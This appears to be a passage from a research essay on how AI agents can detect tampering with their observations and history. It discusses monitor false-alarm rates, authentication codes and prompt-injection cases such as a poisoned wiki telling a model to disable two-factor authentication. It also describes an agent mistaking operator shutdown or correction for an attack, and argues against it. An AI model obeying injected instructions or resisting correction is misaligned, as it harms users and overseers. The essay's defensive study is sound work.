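Another version of the objection is that models detect unfamiliar style. Napa and colleagues tested this by giving models another model's reasoning, with or without edits. If detection depended on familiarity with a model's own way of reasoning, models should find edits to their own text more easily than edits to another model's. The four models found both kinds of edits about equally well, which suggests they were detecting oddities that any careful reader could find.

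Wang and colleagues found several such cues in their tests. Claude models detected far more insertions into their reasoning when another model had rephrased the inserted text, and fewer when the inserted text imitated examples of their own writing. In one set of records, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and its verdicts changed when the researchers removed the tags.

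Experiments on finished, unaltered texts support the same conclusion. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked GPT-5 and four other commercial models which of several programs they had written, and found little sign that they recognized their own work by anything beyond surface cues. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on one another's writing and also concluded that they can't reliably identify their own.

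Information about whether a model wrote a text is often available inside the model, though. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), a Qwen model's stated answers about whether it had written a text were right only 39 percent of the time on average. A method that used the activations of the same model's final layer was right 83 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 99.5 percent when distinguishing the model's writing from people's, but only 66 percent when distinguishing it from a Llama model's. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also found that a classifier trained on activations identified a model's own summaries better than a test based on how probable the model found the text. A developer could therefore probably build a better detector from a model's internal states than by asking the model. Such a detector might still recognise only style, which a forger would reproduce by using the same model.

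The haggis experiment is the best evidence against the view that style alone explains how the model detects prefills. The prefills were the model's own words, written in reply to a different request, so neither their style nor their content should have seemed foreign or harmful. Llama-3.1-70B still flagged them in five subject areas. It was reacting to the mismatch between the prefill and what it would have said at that point in the conversation.

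For a self-monitoring agent, whether a sentence matches what it intended to say matters more than whether it wrote the sentence. If someone pastes a sentence the agent wrote yesterday into today's reply, the reply has still been altered. But comparing the text with the model's intention works only to the extent that the intention is specific. If the model would have answered "tea" or "coffee" with equal probability, a tamperer can choose either word without causing any more surprise than the model's own choice would.

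## What should an agent do when prediction and observation disagree?

An agent that predicted seven files and sees eight has to decide whether to carry on as before or change course. Since the mismatch alone doesn't show its cause, the agent has to judge how likely each possible cause is, and how much harm its response would do if that judgement were wrong.

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose someone tampers with one step in 10,000, and a monitor flags 90 percent of tampered steps and 1 percent of clean ones. In a million steps, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 tampered steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so 90/(90 + 9,999) = 0.9 percent of its alarms are correct. A task of 300 steps has about a 3 percent chance of containing any tampering and a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

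The alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of tampering about ninetyfold, from 0.01 to 0.9 percent. A second check with the same error rates starts from this higher probability. The table shows what happens if the checks are independent and the agent acts only when all of them raise an alarm.

| Number of checks | Tampered steps flagged, per million steps | Clean steps flagged, per million steps | Chance that an alarm is right |
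|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The price is that two checks together miss 19 percent of the tampering and three miss 27 percent.

It is hard to make the second check independent of the first. If an app has a new login page, a monitor that flags the page will probably flag it again a second later. If half of the first check's false alarms also set off the second, then when both raise an alarm, they are right only 1.6 percent of the time. The second check can also miss tampering, because someone who falsified one folder listing can falsify the next. A better second check uses a different method. For example, the agent could check how much disk space is free instead of listing the folder again.

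Attackers also target some steps more than others. If they tampered with one payment in 100, a single alarm during a payment would have a 48 percent chance of being right. The same alarm can therefore justify stopping a payment but not a file search.

### How people divide the blame for an error

People have a similar problem when a movement misses its target. In 2009, Kunlin Wei and Konrad Körding proposed that the nervous system estimates whether an error is *relevant*, meaning that it reflects the system's own calibration and should change the next movement. *Error Size Shape Relationships between Motor Variability and Implicit Motor Adaptation* summarises the idea: people adapt more to small errors, which they attribute to their own miscalibration, than to large ones, which they attribute to outside sources.

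To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person's own errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, outside disturbances are equally likely to cause any error up to 60 degrees in either direction, and both kinds of error are equally common. The part of each error that should affect the next movement is the error multiplied by the probability that it is the person's own.

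| Error | Probability that it is the person's own | Part that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 85% | 4.3° |
| 10° | 56% | 5.6° |
| 15° | 10% | 1.4° |
| 20° | 0.3% | 0.1° |

An error of 20 degrees would therefore change the next movement less than an error of 5 degrees.

Other researchers doubt that judgements of relevance explain how people adapt. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, found that automatic corrections depended on the size of the error only below 6 degrees, and that learning reached a similar final level for a wide range of errors. This looks more like a ceiling on the correction than like the near-zero response in the last row of the table. *The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* offers another explanation for weak learning from large errors. Earlier experiments measured learning in the direction people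 planned to move, but people may learn about the direction they actually moved, and a large error separates the two. A rival model in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning* also estimates whether an error has an outside cause, but uses the estimate in nearly the opposite way, with the automatic system correcting the errors it attributes to the outside world.

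Knowing the cause of an error seems to reduce adaptation but not eliminate it. In *External error attribution dampens efferent-based predictions but not proprioceptive changes*, Gastrock, Modchalingam and colleagues (2020) made it obvious that the error came from outside, either by demonstrating the cursor's rotation on every trial or by letting people see their own hand. People still adapted automatically, but less.

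An error can also have several causes at once. Berniker and Körding (2008), in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization*, modelled a nervous system that estimates how much of an error comes from each source. In a simple version of such a model, each source's share is proportional to its uncertainty. If the variance for the world is four times the variance for the body, the model assigns 8 degrees of a 10-degree error to the world and 2 to the body. The division affects what the person does next, because an error attributed to a change in one arm should alter that arm's movements everywhere but not the other arm's.

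*Motor Control* describes an experiment that fits this idea. People steered one cursor using both hands, which were hidden from view, while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path. The non-dominant hand, which is usually less reliable, corrected and adapted more. Follow-up experiments showed that the hand that had recently made more errors learned more.

This is a reasonable rule, but an agent following it can blame the wrong part. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* reports that people who moved their arm against an unfamiliar force also recalibrated their senses, although their senses had been accurate. The model had predicted this, because the nervous system is uncertain about the source of the error. An agent that divides blame in the same way could lose trust in an accurate tool because someone had tampered with another tool that it suspected less.

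### Learning from a surprise without believing it completely

In the base-rate example, 99 percent of alarms come from clean steps. Many of these would be caused by a real change that the agent's world model had missed, such as a redesigned page, so updating the model is usually right. But an agent that updates fully after every surprise will also learn whatever a tamperer shows it.

Discounting large surprises protects against a single absurd observation, but an attacker can avoid the discount by making small changes, as in the slow drift described earlier. The discount also makes the agent slow to accept real changes. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), agents in simulated environments kept false beliefs after observations contradicted them. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the agents' history, success rates rose markedly, so the agents could do the tasks once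 they had the right belief.

*Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* describes a model of human learning that avoids some of this trade-off. The model keeps separate estimates for the body and the world, and the world estimate applies only in some circumstances. After an error, the model updates the world estimate in proportion to the probability that it is relevant, and stores it for later use.

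An agent could handle the eighth file similarly, by recording that this server adds a file after a deletion and leaving its general rule about deletions unchanged. If it later finds that an intruder added the file, it has to remove only the rule about this server.

### An accurate alarm can make an agent worse

Detecting a problem is useful only if the response helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a *critic* that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic had an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's text.

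On questions that required facts from several documents, undoing steps reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 to 38 percent and Qwen-3-8B's from 57 to 53 percent. GLM-4.7's stayed at 70 percent.

Three numbers determine whether a response helps. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that the response rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

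change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The expected gain is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot test with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so the response helps only an agent that fails more than 82 percent of its tasks. Qwen failed 89 percent of them, which gives an expected gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best response raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. If the agent had failed only half of the tasks, the same values of r and d would have lowered its success rate by 22 percentage points.

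Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even if the system had perfectly predicted which runs would fail and intervened only in those, success on the document questions would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. With Qwen, the success rate was 57 percent without interruptions, 51 percent when the critic interrupted, and 49 percent with equally frequent random interruptions. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Once interrupted, it often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search.

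A critic can also achieve a high AUC by detecting difficult tasks or weak models, without detecting when a particular run goes wrong (*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, 2026). The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

Agents' own uncertainty is an even weaker guide early in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared five measures of it. Halfway through a task, none predicted failure with an average AUC above 0.60. The best one, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85 only when the task was complete.

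These experiments counted completed tasks and involved no tampering. An interruption that ruins an answer may be worthwhile if it prevents a theft, so the formula needs a weight for harm when the consequences could extend beyond the task.

### Look again, wait or stop?

An agent has several possible responses to a mismatch, and each fails in different circumstances.

| Response | What it can fix | When it fails |
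|---|---|---|
| Repeat the observation | A temporary fault or outdated result | The tamperer returns the same false result |
| Query another channel | A false result from one source | Both channels depend on the same source |
| Pause | Harm from the next action | The harm has already happened, or delay is itself harmful |
| Report to a person | A question that the agent can't settle | The person gets too many false alarms, or the report passes through the tamperer |
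| Revise the world model | A wrong or outdated expectation | The observation was false |

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* that repeating an observation can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. They ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and, at one point in each run, either left the observation alone or replaced it with the one from two actions earlier. They then continued each run from the same state, once normally and once with an extra "look" command. When the observation was correct, the extra command turned failure into success on 2 of 106 tasks and success into failure on 6. When the observation was outdated, those numbers were 17 and 10. A second set of 100 tasks showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

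In another test with outdated observations, Xiao and colleagues repeated the command but hid its result from the agent. This still rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full command had rescued, so seeing the correct observation may not have been the main benefit. A successful retry is therefore poor evidence that the agent has found out what was wrong.

They also built a program that estimated both whether the observation was wrong and whether looking again would help. It raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 percent over 300 runs. A plain anomaly detector that intervened about equally often reached 72.3 percent, so an advantage from predicting the benefit of looking again is plausible but not yet clear.

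Waiting is sometimes better than any of these responses. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help, typically within two steps on computer tasks and three on websites, although one recovery took 78 steps. Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict which errors would last. It identified 59 to 75 percent of them, depending on the agent. They didn't test whether intervening in those cases would have helped.

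These were the agents' own mistakes, and a tamperer could keep interfering for as long as the agent waits. Waiting also makes no sense just before an irreversible action. If pausing would prevent the harm completely, it is worthwhile when

probability of tampering × harm > cost of pausing

In the base-rate example, pausing after one alarm is justified only if the harm it would prevent is at least 112 times the loss from pausing. After two independent alarms, 2.2 times is enough. An agent could therefore keep reading files after a single alarm, run a quick second check before editing a file, and stop before sending money.

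If an agent reported every alarm to a person at these rates, nearly all the reports would be false, and the person would soon learn to dismiss them. A report is more useful if it includes the prediction, the observation and the result of a second check, so that the person can judge the cause without repeating the work.

### Authentication instead of inference

A system can detect some tampering without predicting anything. A tool can send its output with a *message authentication code*, a short string computed from the output and a secret key. The harness holds the same key and repeats the calculation. If someone has changed "seven" to "eight" in transit, the two strings won't match. If the calculation also includes a new random number from the agent's request, a replayed old answer will fail the check too.

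Such a check rarely raises a false alarm. If faults spoiled the code on one clean message in a million, and tampering affected one message in 10,000, as before, about 99 percent of failed checks would be due to tampering. The monitor at the start of this section needed three independent alarms to be that reliable.

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, similarly argues for building integrity into agents. The title refers to a military model of decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A fighter pilot could mostly trust the instruments, but an agent on the web takes its observations from sources that an adversary may control. A language model also processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as the same kind of text, so an attack in ordinary language can look just like normal operation and be hard for an anomaly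 detector to find.

The essay goes further and argues that AI systems can't verify their own integrity, because the check would use the same corrupted mechanism. This claim seems too strong for a monitor that runs separately from the agent and doesn't read its conversation, but the problem is serious for an agent that looks for tampering by rereading its own altered history.

The essay acknowledges that authentication has a different gap, because a signature covers data but not its meaning. A code on the file listing proves that the listing came from the tool and that nobody changed it afterwards. If an intruder has replaced the tool, the false listing will still have a valid code. If the intruder has added a file to the folder, the listing will be authentic and accurate. A signature on a summary of a long conversation proves that the harness wrote the summary, but the summary may still be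 wrong.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example in which a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on an internal company wiki. The address is genuine, but an attacker has edited the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Authenticating the wiki wouldn't help. The model should notice that an IT department would be unlikely to ask for this, and check with the user before it changes anything. This requires comparing the instructions with an expectation, so authentication and prediction cover different parts of the problem.

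### What OpenAI tells its models to trust

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat an instruction in a web page as information about the page, unless someone with authority has told it to follow the page's instructions. OpenAI reports that training models on this order makes them better at resisting malicious instructions in tool outputs.

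How much a model should trust a tool's output also depends on where the output comes from. An agent instruction file in the user's current folder is probably more trustworthy than an unknown text file in the downloads folder, and the model shouldn't trust a random web page at all.

These rules mainly govern which instructions to obey, but much tampering contains no instruction. An altered account balance, for example, gives the model a false fact. The guidance on actions is more useful in such cases. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. It should prefer reversible actions and make backups before irreversible ones. OpenAI also warns that too many requests for confirmation can train users to approve everything automatically.

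The model's own earlier messages have no authority either. This limits the damage from a forged message in which the model appears to have decided that a safety rule doesn't apply. The same document states that developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. A model that finds words it didn't write in its own turn therefore shouldn't assume an attack, because a developer may have put them there legitimately.

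### When an agent blames tampering for its own mistakes

An agent that watches for tampering can wrongly blame outside interference for its own mistakes, somewhat as a patient with delusions of control attributes their own movements to an outside force. It can't rule out its own mistakes just by checking its work. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 factual questions and then judged its answers. It approved 98 percent of the correct answers, but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose an agent with these rates thinks a mismatch is equally likely to come from its own mistake or from outside. If it checks its work and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a mistake should fall only from 50 percent to 0.68/(0.68 + 0.98), or 41 percent.

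As in the experiments on recognising a model's own writing, the model's internal activations contained more information than its verdicts. The activations weakly predicted which wrong answers the model could correct, with an AUC of 0.61, while its stated confidence and token probabilities did not predict this at all.

It is less clear whether models are biased towards excusing themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge actions more leniently when they appear to be the model's own, but it tested simple prompts, not long tasks. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely rejected a false claim in their own reasoning, but often did so when the same claim appeared to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Rejecting the claim more often didn't make their final answers more accurate, because models often work out the right answer without mentioning the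 error.

Other experiments suggest caution about this conclusion. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain of companies had to trace a fault to its source. In chains of three companies, GPT agents were right 13 percent of the time when the fault began in their own company and 44 percent when it began in another. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the fault, which suggests that the agents were not excusing themselves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents in a two-player game showed less self-serving blame than people did, although they chose the middle of the scale in 74 percent of trials. Agents can also make the reverse mistake, as in *XYEval* (2026), where they often presented a user's misleading advice as their own idea.

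A more dangerous error is to treat legitimate correction as tampering. Operators stop agents, edit their instructions, shorten their histories and sometimes steer their activations to make them safer. These are all deliberate changes from outside, and they may contradict what the agent predicted. The *Model Spec* forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own, and requires agents to pass stop requests on to any agents working for them. An agent could break these rules while believing it was defending its operators against an intruder.

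The agent's response should therefore be safe even if its suspicion is wrong. It can stop the risky action, keep the evidence and report to its operators, preferably through a channel that the suspected tamperer can't alter. It shouldn't hide, disable controls or work around an order to stop. Obeying the order keeps the operators in control if it is genuine, and usually only wastes time if an attacker forged it. That is a smaller risk than letting agents decide for themselves which orders to stop are real. A forged order could do more damage in the middle of a bank transfer or a database update, so OpenAI tells its models to prepare for a sudden shutdown before they begin an action they can't undo.
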